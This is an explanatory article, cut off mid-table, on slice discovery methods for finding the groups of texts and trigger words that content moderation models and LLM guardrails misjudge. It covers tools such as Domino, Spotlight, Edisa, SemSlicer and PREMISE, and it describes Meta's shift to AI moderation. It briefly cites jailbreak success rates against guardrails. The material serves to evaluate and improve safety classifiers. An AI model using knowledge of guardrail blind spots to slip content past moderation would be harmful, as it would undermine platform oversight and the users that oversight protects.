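# Automatically finding the hidden failure slices of content moderation models

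## Moderation models and the errors that averages hide

A content moderation model is a machine learning model that decides whether a text breaks the rules of the service that carries it. Social networks run these models on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. A good model is right about the great majority of texts, but its mistakes are often concentrated in certain kinds of text. For example, it may handle nearly all harmless messages correctly but flag a large share of those that mention a particular religion, because it reacts to a word rather than to the message's meaning. Such messages can be so small a part of the total that these errors barely affect the model's overall accuracy. Researchers have therefore built tools that automatically search for these groups of messages and the words that trigger the errors, so that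 developers can fix the model.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest moderation model takes one text and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. Developers build it by fine-tuning a small pre-trained language model (DistilBERT is a common choice in research), which means training it further on many thousands of comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Someone then chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and comments that score above it count as harmful and those below it as safe. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can drastically change how biased a model appears, since the same scores produce different mistakes at different thresholds.

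A guardrail is a moderation model that screens the prompts or responses of a language model. Many guardrails are themselves language models, fine-tuned to read an exchange and write a verdict. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open guardrail of the same name, which takes a user's prompt and the chatbot's response and judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal verdict helps detect when a chatbot turns away an innocent question. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a helpful answer and a refusal are both harmless, so only the refusal verdict distinguishes them. In the same study, using WildGuard reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 79.8% to 2.4%.

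Moderation models make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that the model flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it passes as safe. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the model flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it passes. Raising the threshold for flagging a text generally lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate.

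### Failure slices

A failure slice is a group of texts with something in common on which the model errs far more often than on average. In symbols, let f(x) be the model's verdict on a text x and y(x) the correct label. A set S of texts is a failure slice if

P(f(x) ≠ y(x) | x in S) ≥ P(f(x) ≠ y(x)) + δ

for some sizeable margin δ, and if S is also coherent, meaning that its members share a property a person could name. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, ask for both conditions, and it is easy to see why the first is too weak alone. The set of all the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100%, yet it is useless as a finding, because nothing in it indicates which messages will fail tomorrow. In practice one also wants a minimum size, since a handful of texts can have a terrible error rate by luck. There is no natural value for δ. Whoever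 runs the search has to pick one.

To see how a slice escapes notice, take 100,000 harmless messages, of which 1% belong to a slice that the model handles badly.

| | Harmless messages | False-positive rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the slice | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 3% | 2,970 |
| All messages | 100,000 | 3.37% | 3,370 |

People in the slice lose two in five messages, but this raises the overall error rate only from 3% to 3.37%. If the slice is a fraction p of the messages, with error rate s, and the rest have error rate r, the overall rate is r + p(s − r). When p is small, even a large difference between s and r barely changes the overall rate. If the model flagged every message in the slice, the overall rate would still be only 3.97%.

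A spot check does not help much either, because checking 1,000 random harmless messages gives a false-positive rate with a standard error of about 0.57 percentage points, more than the 0.37 points that the slice adds. Reading through the mistakes is also unreliable, since only about 12 in every 100 false positives come from the slice, and they are scattered among the others. Eyuboglu and colleagues make this point with 155 pictures that a standard image classifier got wrong when detecting cars. Finding patterns in them by eye is slow and difficult, although one pattern (photographs taken from inside the car) is obvious once somebody has named it.

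The gap also appears in real moderation data. CivilComments contains nearly 2 million reader comments with human toxicity ratings, posted on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), and 450,000 of them also have labels for the identities they mention. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the usual test on this dataset, which splits the comments for each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, making 16 groups. A model's score is its worst-group accuracy, meaning its lowest accuracy on any group.

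*WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that set up this test, found that a DistilBERT classifier with ordinary training was right on 92.2% of comments overall but only 56.0% in its worst group, little better than chance. The model is old, but averages can hide the same kind of gap in newer ones. The high average is also less impressive given how few comments are toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) puts the toxic share of the whole collection at about 8%, so a program that passed every comment would be right about 92% of the time.

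To measure worst-group accuracy, somebody must choose the groups beforehand and pay people to label which texts belong to each one. The eight identities, for example, do not include sports fans or people who quote song lyrics. Slice discovery is the automatic search for failure slices without group labels.

### Correlation, reliance and error

The tools in this field test three different claims about a word: that it correlates with a label in the training data, that the model relies on it, and that this reliance causes errors on real traffic. It is easy to take evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

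Suppose a company trains a moderation model on comments from a football site, where most mentions of the referee are insults. In this data, the word "referee" correlates with the label "toxic", as a simple count would show. The correlation is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not part of the task, since mentioning a referee does not in itself make a comment toxic.

Even so, the model may have learned to ignore the word "referee", because the insults in the same comments predict the label better. To test this, one can replace "referee" with "timekeeper" in many harmless comments and compare the scores before and after. If the scores stay the same, there is correlation without reliance, meaning that the word is correlated with the label but the model doesn't actually use it. A small change like this, which adds or removes a suspected word without changing the correct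 label, is called a counterfactual edit.

Suppose the company trains a second model on the same data, and in this one the word "referee" adds 0.2 to the score. The model relies on the word, but this may cause no errors. If harmless comments about referees would otherwise score around 0.1, they now score 0.3, still well under a threshold of 0.5. The reliance would also cause no errors if the company ran the model on a cooking site where the word never comes up. Borkan and colleagues describe the first situation as a small score shift, in which texts about one group get consistently higher scores, but a single threshold still separates harmful from harmless texts both inside and outside the group.

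With a larger shift, some harmless texts about the group outscore harmful texts about other things, and no threshold works for everyone. Borkan and colleagues measure this by pairing each harmless text that mentions the group with each harmful text that does not, and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the harmless text scores lower. A value of 1 means it always does, while a low value suggests false positives within the group at many thresholds.

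The third claim becomes true when the second model is used on the football site again. A heated but harmless comment that would have scored 0.35 now scores 0.55, and the model flags it. If this happens to enough harmless comments, the site has a failure slice. Confirming this requires a correctly labeled sample of the site's own messages, and word counts and edited sentences are not substitutes for it.

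A high error rate on comments that contain a word does not prove that the word causes the errors. Comments that mention referees could have a high error rate because so many of them are sarcastic, in which case deleting the word would change nothing. The surest way to know the cause is to build it into the training data. Eyuboglu and colleagues selected celebrity photographs so that neckties and eyeglasses went together, with a correlation of 0.8, and trained a model to detect neckties. The model was correct for 99.1% of all the people without a tie, but for only 51.9% of those who wore glasses and no tie. Outside such experiments, the cause is not known in advance, and a team that infers it from the error rate alone can easily waste effort removing a word that the model never used from the training data.

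### Triggers and legitimate evidence

A trigger is a word or phrase that shifts a moderation model's verdict although it does not settle whether the text is harmful. Triggers are hard to distinguish from words the model should respond to, such as an insult aimed at another user, which is evidence of abuse. The name of a religion is not evidence of abuse, but in a collection of online comments it can turn up more often in toxic comments than in others, just as insults do, and a trained model can raise the score for both.

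Borkan and colleagues note that toxicity models have wrongly associated the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity. They suggest that this may come from the makeup of the user pool, the prejudices of the people who label comments, or the way comments are selected for labeling. The word itself doesn't show whether any of these caused the association. A person has to use the policy to distinguish an insult from the name of a religion, because no calculation on the data can do so.

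Whether a word is evidence of a violation also depends on the policy. The name of a painkiller is reasonable evidence that a listing breaks the rules on a marketplace that bans the sale of medicines, but it is an everyday topic on a forum for people with chronic pain, and a model that reacts to it there has a trigger. Many words fall somewhere in between. For example, "kill" is some evidence of a violent request, but very weak evidence in a question about software.

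Rao and colleagues assembled WildGuardMix, a set of about 92,000 labelled examples across 13 risk categories, with 5,299 human-labelled items for testing. Most of the examples are prompts and responses generated by language models. The set deliberately includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, as well as harmful requests, both plain and disguised as jailbreaks.

Even with written instructions, people do not fully agree on the labels. Three annotators judged each test item in WildGuardMix. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful responses and 0.72 for refusals. So some of the "errors" in any slice will be cases where reasonable people disagree with the label, and someone has to read the texts before concluding that the model is at fault.

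### Meta's move to AI moderation

These questions have become more pressing in 2026, as large platforms shift decisions from people to models. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, and rely less on outside contractors. In its early tests, the systems caught twice as much content soliciting adult sex as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

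By June, language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests from human reviewers, and the goal for some categories was 90% or more by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions, which could carry old labelling habits into the new models.

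Some employees are unhappy with the results. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays what several of them told the Guardian in November: the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often take down posts that break no rule. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. (The best-known mishap of the autumn, the suspension of the No Kings protest coalition's Instagram account in October, is poor evidence either way. Wallace reports that Meta blamed first the account's unusually high activity and then its network security systems, neither of which has much to do with judging a text.)

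The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a batch of posts and the models make 870, which is 13% fewer. Mistakes on posts in one small language could still have risen from 10 to 60 if mistakes on all other posts fell from 990 to 810. Neither the average nor the employees' accounts, which are anecdotes, can show whether this has happened.

Meta's other error figures also need careful reading. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision (the share of removals that were correct) of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that less than 0.1% of all content was removed incorrectly. That sounds far better mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of content. Neither measure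 counts the harmful posts that stayed up.

Meta recognises the problem with averages. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of content each quarter for spam and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so an overall precision figure mostly reflects spam. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each type of harm before adding up the mistakes. This works for categories Meta has already defined, but if its models were removing boxing fans' match reports as incitement, the violence figure would still hide those errors.

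## Grouping a model's errors into slices

Slice discovery tools look for groups of errors that nobody has defined in advance. They compare a model's verdicts with the correct labels on a sample of texts and return clusters of similar texts with many errors. A person then reads the clusters and tries to describe them. The tools are worth running, but they find topics better than single words, and people often misread the clusters.

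### From labelled texts to a ranked list

The first step is to run the moderation model on labelled texts that it did not see in training. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that large models fit their training data almost perfectly. The few mistakes they make on that data therefore reveal little about how they will do on new messages.

Next, a model turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding can come from the moderation model's last layer, just before the verdict, or from a separate pre-trained model. A separate model doesn't need access to the inside of the moderation model, so it also works for a guardrail that a company only offers over the internet.

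Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Domino* that, on photographs, embeddings from a separate model were better at recovering known slices than the tested model's own embeddings, by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the errors came from a spurious correlation. A model that relies on a feature probably represents it in its last layer, which would explain the smaller gap. Someone looking for triggers therefore has more reason to use the model's own embeddings than the average result suggests.

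In the third step, slice discovery tools cluster messages using information about the model's errors as well as the messages' content, so that wrongly flagged cooking messages can form a cluster of their own. Ordinary clustering would put messages about cooking in one group and messages about football in another, with the errors scattered across both.

The tools then rank the clusters in different ways. Domino ranks clusters by the gap between the model's verdicts and the correct labels, largest first, while PlaneSpot, a 2023 tool, multiplies a cluster's error rate by its number of errors (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023, *Where Does My Model Underperform?*). Under PlaneSpot's rule, a cluster of 20 texts with 12 errors scores 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. A cluster of 400 texts with 60 errors scores 0.15 × 60 = 9 and ranks higher, even though its error rate is a quarter as high. Which ranking is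 better depends on whether the team wants to find the worst failures or the ones that affect the most people.

The last step is to describe each cluster in words. Domino does this automatically for pictures, using an embedding model that places pictures and phrases in the same space. It averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common label, and picks the phrase closest to the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of misjudged cars would usually be "car". For text, researchers have instead listed the words that are unusually common in a cluster, or shown some of its texts to a language model and asked what they share.

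### Domino's mixture model

Domino does its clustering with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups and estimates how likely each text is to belong to each group. It chooses the groups that maximise

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here i runs over the texts and j over the clusters, and φ stands for everything the fitting procedure can adjust. P(Sⱼ) is the share of texts in cluster j. P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) measures how well the text's embedding zᵢ fits the cluster, assuming that the cluster's embeddings follow a normal distribution (a cloud of points around a centre). The last two factors are the share of the cluster's texts with the same correct label yᵢ as this text and the share with the same verdict ŷᵢ. The fitting procedure alternates between assigning texts to clusters and updating each cluster's centre, spread and shares,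 until the total stops rising.

To see what the last two factors do, suppose the model flagged a harmless message about kitchen knives, and two clusters fit its embedding equally well. Both clusters consist almost entirely of harmless messages, but the model flagged 10% of the messages in cluster A and 80% in cluster B. The verdict factor for this message is then 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B, so the message probably goes to B. A similar message that the model passed probably goes to A.

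The exponent γ sets how much the model's errors influence the clusters. At γ = 0, errors have no influence and the clusters are ordinary topics. At γ = 1, the verdict factor favours B by 8 to 1, and at γ = 10, the setting that Johnson and colleagues used, by about a billion to one. The embedding factor can easily outweigh even that, because each embedding contains hundreds of numbers. If γ is too high, the clusters group errors that have no common subject.

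Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a weak slice they had built in. In some cases a subgroup was rare in the training data, in some it was often mislabeled, and in others a spurious correlation tied a feature to the label. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools. The cases used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, so it is unclear how well the figure carries over to text.

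In these tests, Domino did worse on photographs with a spurious correlation than a much cruder method that sorts examples by correct label and model verdict. This is probably because when a model relies heavily on one feature, most of its false positives have that feature, so they already form a decent slice. Before installing anything, a moderation team can try the cruder method in an afternoon by reading the false positives and false negatives separately.

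### Spotlight and manifold compactness

Spotlight, an earlier tool by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, does not divide up the whole dataset. It searches for one region of the embedding space where the model does badly, as measured by the loss, a number that is high for confident mistakes and low for near misses. Each text gets a weight that depends on its distance from a centre μ:

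kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

A text at the centre has weight 1, and texts beyond a certain distance have weight 0. A larger τ makes the region smaller. The tool moves the centre and adjusts τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, while keeping the total weight Σ kᵢ above a minimum S. Without that minimum, the region would shrink to the single text with the highest loss. To find a second region, the tool lowers the losses of the texts it has already covered and searches again.

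d'Eon and colleagues tried this on 20,000 Amazon reviews, with a DistilBERT model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. They had trouble seeing any pattern by reading the reviews in each region, so they listed the words that were unusually common there. The first region turned out to be reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative because it had learned only from English. Another contained reviews that mention customer service, such as returning a product. By comparison, the individual reviews with the highest loss were nearly all mislabelled, such as scathing reviews with four or five stars. So sorting a model's mistakes by how bad they are is a good way to find wrong labels, but a poor way to find slices.

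Spotlight's region is always a ball around a centre, and groups of related texts do not have to be ball-shaped. Yu and colleagues start by linking each text to its k nearest neighbours. They call a slice compact if its members are mostly each other's neighbours, and measure this as

MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j in S,

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if text j is among the nearest neighbours of text i and 0 otherwise. This is the average number of nearest neighbours that a text in the slice has inside the slice. A slice can score well even if it is long and curved, with members at opposite ends that are far apart, as long as a chain of neighbours connects them.

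Their tool gives each text a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn,

where n is the number of texts and α is the largest share of them that the slice may contain. The first sum rewards texts with high loss, the second rewards texts whose neighbours are also in the slice, and λ sets the balance. On 886 image cases with known slices, the tool beat Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on every measure. For slices caused by a spurious correlation, 47% of the ten texts or images it ranked highest belonged to the true slice, compared with 36% for Domino.

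### A slice of toxic comments

Yu and colleagues also tested all four tools on the errors of a BERT model trained to detect toxicity, using CivilComments, the news-site comments described earlier. They searched the toxic and non-toxic comments separately. The table gives the model's accuracy on the worst slice each tool found.

| | Slice of toxic comments | Slice of non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
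| Manifold compactness | 25.2% | 60.8% |
| PlaneSpot | 46.3% | 96.5% |
| Spotlight | 48.6% | 91.0% |
| Domino | 56.1% | 87.9% |
| All comments of that type | 61.2% | 90.9% |

Manifold compactness found a slice of toxic comments of which the model passed about 75% as safe, compared with 39% of all toxic comments. It also found a slice of non-toxic comments of which the model wrongly flagged 39%, compared with 9% of all non-toxic comments. Two of the other tools returned "failure slices" of non-toxic comments on which the model did at least as well as on the rest. A team should therefore recompute a slice's error rate on fresh texts before discussing what the slice means.

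Yu and colleagues described the slice of toxic comments by giving ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from the toxic comments in general, and asking for the main difference. ChatGPT answered that the slice's comments were detailed historical and ethical discussions that criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. The researchers checked the slice and confirmed that most of its comments were positive about minority groups. They concluded that the model tends to classify very positive comments about minorities as non-toxic, even when they are toxic.

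This is plausible because a comment can defend one group while abusing another. A model that has learned to link kind words about minorities with safe comments would miss the abuse. But ChatGPT's answer contains at least two other explanations. The comments were detailed, and a model may miss one insult in a long argument. They were also about politics, where insults may be subtler. The slice is good evidence that the model fails on some cluster of political comments, but much weaker evidence of why it fails on them.

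### Tools made for text

Most slice discovery research has used images, but *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for text classifiers and a new tool, Edisa. Edisa uses a mixture model much like Domino's, but replaces the correct label with the difference between that label and the classifier's score. If a comment's correct label is 0 (not toxic), a score of 0.55 gives a difference of −0.55 and a score of 0.99 gives −0.99. Edisa can therefore separate near misses from confident mistakes, which Domino cannot do when given only the classifier's verdicts.

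Hua and colleagues fitted Edisa on labelled comments and used it to predict which new, unlabelled comments a classifier would get wrong. They tested three classifiers on toxicity data about gender, race and religion. The best result was for a BERT classifier on comments about religion, where 87% of the 135 comments that Edisa selected were misclassified. The figure was 53% for Domino and 49% for selecting the comments on which the classifier was least confident.

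Edisa's results were less impressive for other classifiers. For RoBERTa, a similar model, its figure on religion was 44%, the same as for picking the least confident comments. For ELECTRA on gender, it was 33%, compared with 44% for picking the least confident comments. Hua and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA made too few mistakes for Edisa to learn from. Today's guardrails would present the same problem, because the more accurate a model is, the more labelled texts it takes to collect enough errors to cluster. Hua and colleagues recommend fitting Edisa on at least twice as many texts as it will be applied to.

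The benchmark also tests whether the tools can recover a known feature. The researchers took misclassified comments that shared one feature, such as mentioning Muslims, mixed them with as many random comments, and counted how many of the first group (the targets) ended up in error slices. For religion, Edisa caught 96% of the targets with a precision of 28%, and Domino caught 88% with a precision of 26%. But if half the comments are targets, a tool that catches 96% of them should have a precision of at least 48%, even if it also puts every random comment in an error slice. The researchers must have calculated precision in some other way, so it is safest to use these figures only to compare the two tools, which scored similarly.

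Edisa puts each text in exactly one slice, and the benchmark assumes that one feature can represent each slice. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that this is too simple. A comment may mention a religion, contain a double negative and quote a song, and any of these could have caused the model to misclassify it.

A newer tool, *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024), focuses on describing a text classifier's systematic errors. It uses two language models in a loop to make the descriptions increasingly precise. A loop like this can reject a description that is too broad, such as "comments about religion", while a single request to a chatbot (as in the CivilComments study) cannot. In tests with people, participants understood a classifier's biases over 25% better, in relative terms, and more quickly when they read these descriptions than when they read examples from the cluster.

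### Asking a person which texts belong

Another approach involves a person in building the slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier to recognise members of a slice, starting from a few texts that somebody has marked as belonging to it or not. The classifier then selects another text for the person to judge, and the researchers retrain it after each answer. Selecting the texts whose membership the classifier was least sure about worked best, and clearly beat selecting them at random.

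The experiments used a public set of comments with toxicity labels, with the labels already in the data taking the place of a person's. The embeddings came from Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. One slice was "disagree", a label based on other readers' reactions to a comment. A small neural network learned to recognise this slice with 85.8% accuracy from labels for 250 of the 12,504 available comments. A simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%. It reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a language model's internal numbers into more interpretable parts.

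Whether 85.8% accuracy is good depends on how common the slice is, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. If only 15% of the comments belonged to the slice, always answering "no" would be right 85% of the time. A team that repeats the experiment should report what share of the slice the classifier finds and what share of the comments it picks actually belong there.

Slices based on identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels. Slices based on reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels, probably because comments about Christians share words like "church", while comments that people disagree with can be about anything.

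These slices were attributes that came with the dataset. The experiments suggest that once a team has a suspicion and some examples, it can find more members of the slice without reading thousands of messages. They do not show that a toxicity model makes more mistakes on comments with these attributes, or that any word in those comments triggers mistakes.

### How often people's explanations are right

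All of these tools depend on someone drawing the right conclusion from a cluster. Johnson and colleagues tested how often people do. They trained an image model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four slices of photographs in which the model often missed the object. As a baseline, the researchers also made four slices per kind by picking the model's misses at random, which brought the total to 60.

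The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, some from each source, without knowing which source a slice came from. For every slice, they looked at 20 photographs, described a group on which they thought the model did badly, ticked the photographs that matched their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three participants saw each slice, and the study collected 180 descriptions in total.

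The researchers then checked the hypotheses on other photographs. For a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", they searched the dataset for matching photographs, confirmed up to 40 of them by hand, and measured how often the model detected the broccoli. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on typical photographs of broccoli. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

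| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from its slices were still wrong. People also did surprisingly well with random misses, which suggests that some of this model's weaknesses were easy to spot.

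Participants found the tools' slices easier to describe than the random ones. Their descriptions matched an average of about 13 of the 20 photographs in the tools' slices, compared with about 9 for the random misses. But a good match did not make a hypothesis more likely to be correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were right 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% average for the two tools. All three participants gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the tools' slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

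A tidy cluster can mislead because the tools select for errors. Suppose a moderation model flags 6% of all harmless messages, and also 6% of harmless messages about hunting, or 24 out of 400. The model is then no worse on hunting than it is overall. But a tool that looks for similar texts with many errors might return a cluster of 25 hunting messages, 20 of which the model flagged. A reader could conclude from this 80% error rate that the model has a problem with hunting, when the tool has just collected most of the model's ordinary mistakes on that topic.

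The study was small and used photographs, and its participants had no special knowledge of the subject. Experienced moderators may do better with comments. But it takes seconds to see what 20 photographs have in common and much longer with 20 comments, as d'Eon and colleagues found with the Amazon reviews.

### Collecting every text that fits a description

The obvious remedy is to test the description on all the texts that fit it. In the hunting example, this means finding all 400 messages and calculating their error rate, which is 6%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool for doing this, and cites the study by Johnson and colleagues as a reason to build it. The user gives a criterion, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question ("Is the text related to Muslim?"). A large language model answers the question for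 eight example texts, and a smaller, cheaper one uses these examples to answer it for every text in the dataset.

The most accurate automatic version of SemSlicer cost about $1.70 per criterion for 6,000 comments, while the researchers estimated that paying people to do the same work would cost $432. They tested the tool on 26 slices with known members, from two datasets of hateful or toxic text and two of reviews. The model under study did significantly worse than average on seven of these slices. SemSlicer identified all seven and gave one false alarm, which is about what one would expect by chance from this many tests. A team that checks hundreds of criteria will need a stricter standard of significance.

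SemSlicer did this even though its slices were far from perfect. The researchers scored them with F1, which is 100% only if a slice contains every text it should and no others. The average was 72%, but only 57% on CivilComments and as low as 30% for comments about men. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from gaps in the human labels. The researchers read 40 comments that SemSlicer had wrongly included according to those labels, and judged that 24 did belong, such as comments that mention scripture without naming Christianity.

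Texts wrongly included in a slice can make a failure look milder than it is. The model's accuracy was 93.5% on all comments, 75% on comments that were actually about Black people, and 79% on the comments SemSlicer put in that slice. If the failure were weaker or the slice less accurate, the gap between the slice and all comments could disappear.

SemSlicer can only test a criterion that somebody has already thought of. Yang and colleagues see it as a complement to slice discovery, which can suggest criteria. Finding the right criterion may also take several attempts. A researcher who tried the tool on another dataset first asked for texts about gender, but many of the results merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher then realised that the texts of interest were about imbalances of power.

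### Why single words are hard to find

These tools are more useful for finding topics than triggers. An embedding summarises a whole text, so two messages about gardening end up close together even if only one contains the word "kill". If "kill" is a trigger, the messages that contain it will be spread across gardening, software, sport and other topics.

For example, suppose that a trigger occurs in 5% of harmless messages on every topic. The model flags 40% of the harmless messages that contain it and 3% of the others. The false-positive rate on each topic is then

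0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.85%.

Every topic has the same error rate, so no topic cluster stands out, even though the trigger causes more than a third of all the false positives. Giving errors more influence on the clustering (a higher γ in Domino) can gather the false positives from all the topics into one cluster, but 59% of the messages in that cluster do not contain the trigger. Someone who reads 20 messages from the cluster will see that they are about different things.

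Counting words works much better here, because the trigger is in 41% of the false positives and only 5% of harmless messages. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) introduces PREMISE, a tool that does this systematically, without clustering. It searches for words and combinations of words that distinguish a classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions. To avoid a long list of overlapping patterns, it looks for the set that gives the shortest overall description of the data, where adding a pattern must shorten the description by more than the pattern's own length. In the paper's experiments, PREMISE recovered the true patterns even with large vocabularies or rare mistakes.

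Searching for a word is also much simpler than searching for a concept. When Yang and colleagues searched hotel reviews for the word "location", they found only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list of words and phrases, which they wrote after reading many of the reviews, found only 65%. But if the word itself is the suspected cause of the errors, a plain text search finds every message that contains it, without a language model.

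Even when the messages in a cluster share a word, that word may not be the cause of the errors, as with the sarcastic comments about referees. Wrongly flagged messages that all name a certain religion may also be mostly long, or full of quotations from scripture. Finding the cause requires messages that have only some of these features, such as short, friendly ones that name the religion. More messages like the originals would not show which feature is responsible, because they would tend to share all the same features.

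## Searching training data for words tied to a label

PREMISE and the slice discovery tools need a good supply of a model's mistakes to work from. A team can count the words in a moderation model's labelled training examples before the model has made any mistakes. If 90% of the training prompts that contain "how" have the label "safe", a model can do better in training by treating "how" as a sign of safety. Counting produces a ranked list of such words in minutes, without running the model. A count only measures how strongly a word correlates with a label, so the model may not rely on every word listed, but counts have led researchers to real weaknesses in widely used guardrails.

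### Ranking the words

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a label is among texts that contain a word with how common it is overall:

PMI(w, y) = log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

Here p(y) is the share of all training texts that have the label y, and p(y|w) is the share among texts that contain the word w. PMI is zero if the word makes no difference, positive if the label is more common with the word, and negative if it is less common. Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by p(w, y), the share of all texts that contain the word and also have the label:

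LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

Suppose a team has 10,000 training prompts, half of them harmful. The word "how" appears in 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are safe, so its PMI with the safe label is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, using natural logarithms. The word "blackmail" appears in only 20 prompts, all harmful, so its PMI with the harmful label is log(1/0.5) = 0.69. PMI therefore ranks "blackmail" above "how". LMI reverses the order, with 0.09 × 0.59 = 0.053 for "how" and 0.002 × 0.69 = 0.0014 for "blackmail".

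LMI's order is usually more useful for finding triggers. "How" appears in 50 times as many training examples, so learning its link to the label improves the model's training accuracy more, and "how" will also appear in far more real messages. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used LMI for a similar reason to search a fact-checking dataset for phrases that give away the label. The phrase most tied to false claims was "did not", and 83% of its occurrences were in claims labeled "refutes". A model given only the claims, without the evidence, was right 61.7% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

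PMI can also be useful for finding rare words tied to a label. *Association measures for collocation extraction* (2024) compared sixteen measures for finding word pairs that belong together, and PMI was among those that worked better for rare pairs. The name of a small religious community may occur in only a few dozen training texts, but a model whose predictions depend on that name could misclassify most of the community's messages.

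The trouble is that PMI cannot tell a rare word from a fluke. In the example, "blackmail" ties with every word that occurs once, in a harmful prompt. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, note that researchers had dealt with this by setting arbitrary minimum counts. They propose a standard significance test instead:

z = ( p(y|w) − p₀ ) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of texts with the word, and p₀ is the share expected if the word made no difference, which is 0.5 in the example. A word that occurs once has a z of at most 1, while "blackmail" has a z of 4.5. That is still slightly too low to count as significant if the team tests a whole vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and used a strict correction for the number of tests, which sets the threshold at about 5.

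LMI has the opposite fault. It can rank a very common word highly even if the word is only weakly linked to the label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found this problem in a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it, or neither. The word pair that LMI tied most strongly to "contradiction" was "in the", although only 42% of its occurrences had that label, compared with about a third of all sentences. Román Jaimes replaced p(w, y) with the logarithm of the number of texts, so that frequency counts for less. The top 15 pairs then all had the label at least 83% of the time.

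The table adds a third word, "the", which is in 8,000 of the 10,000 prompts, and shows how the four measures compare.

| Word | Prompts | Most common label | PMI | LMI | LMI with log count | z |
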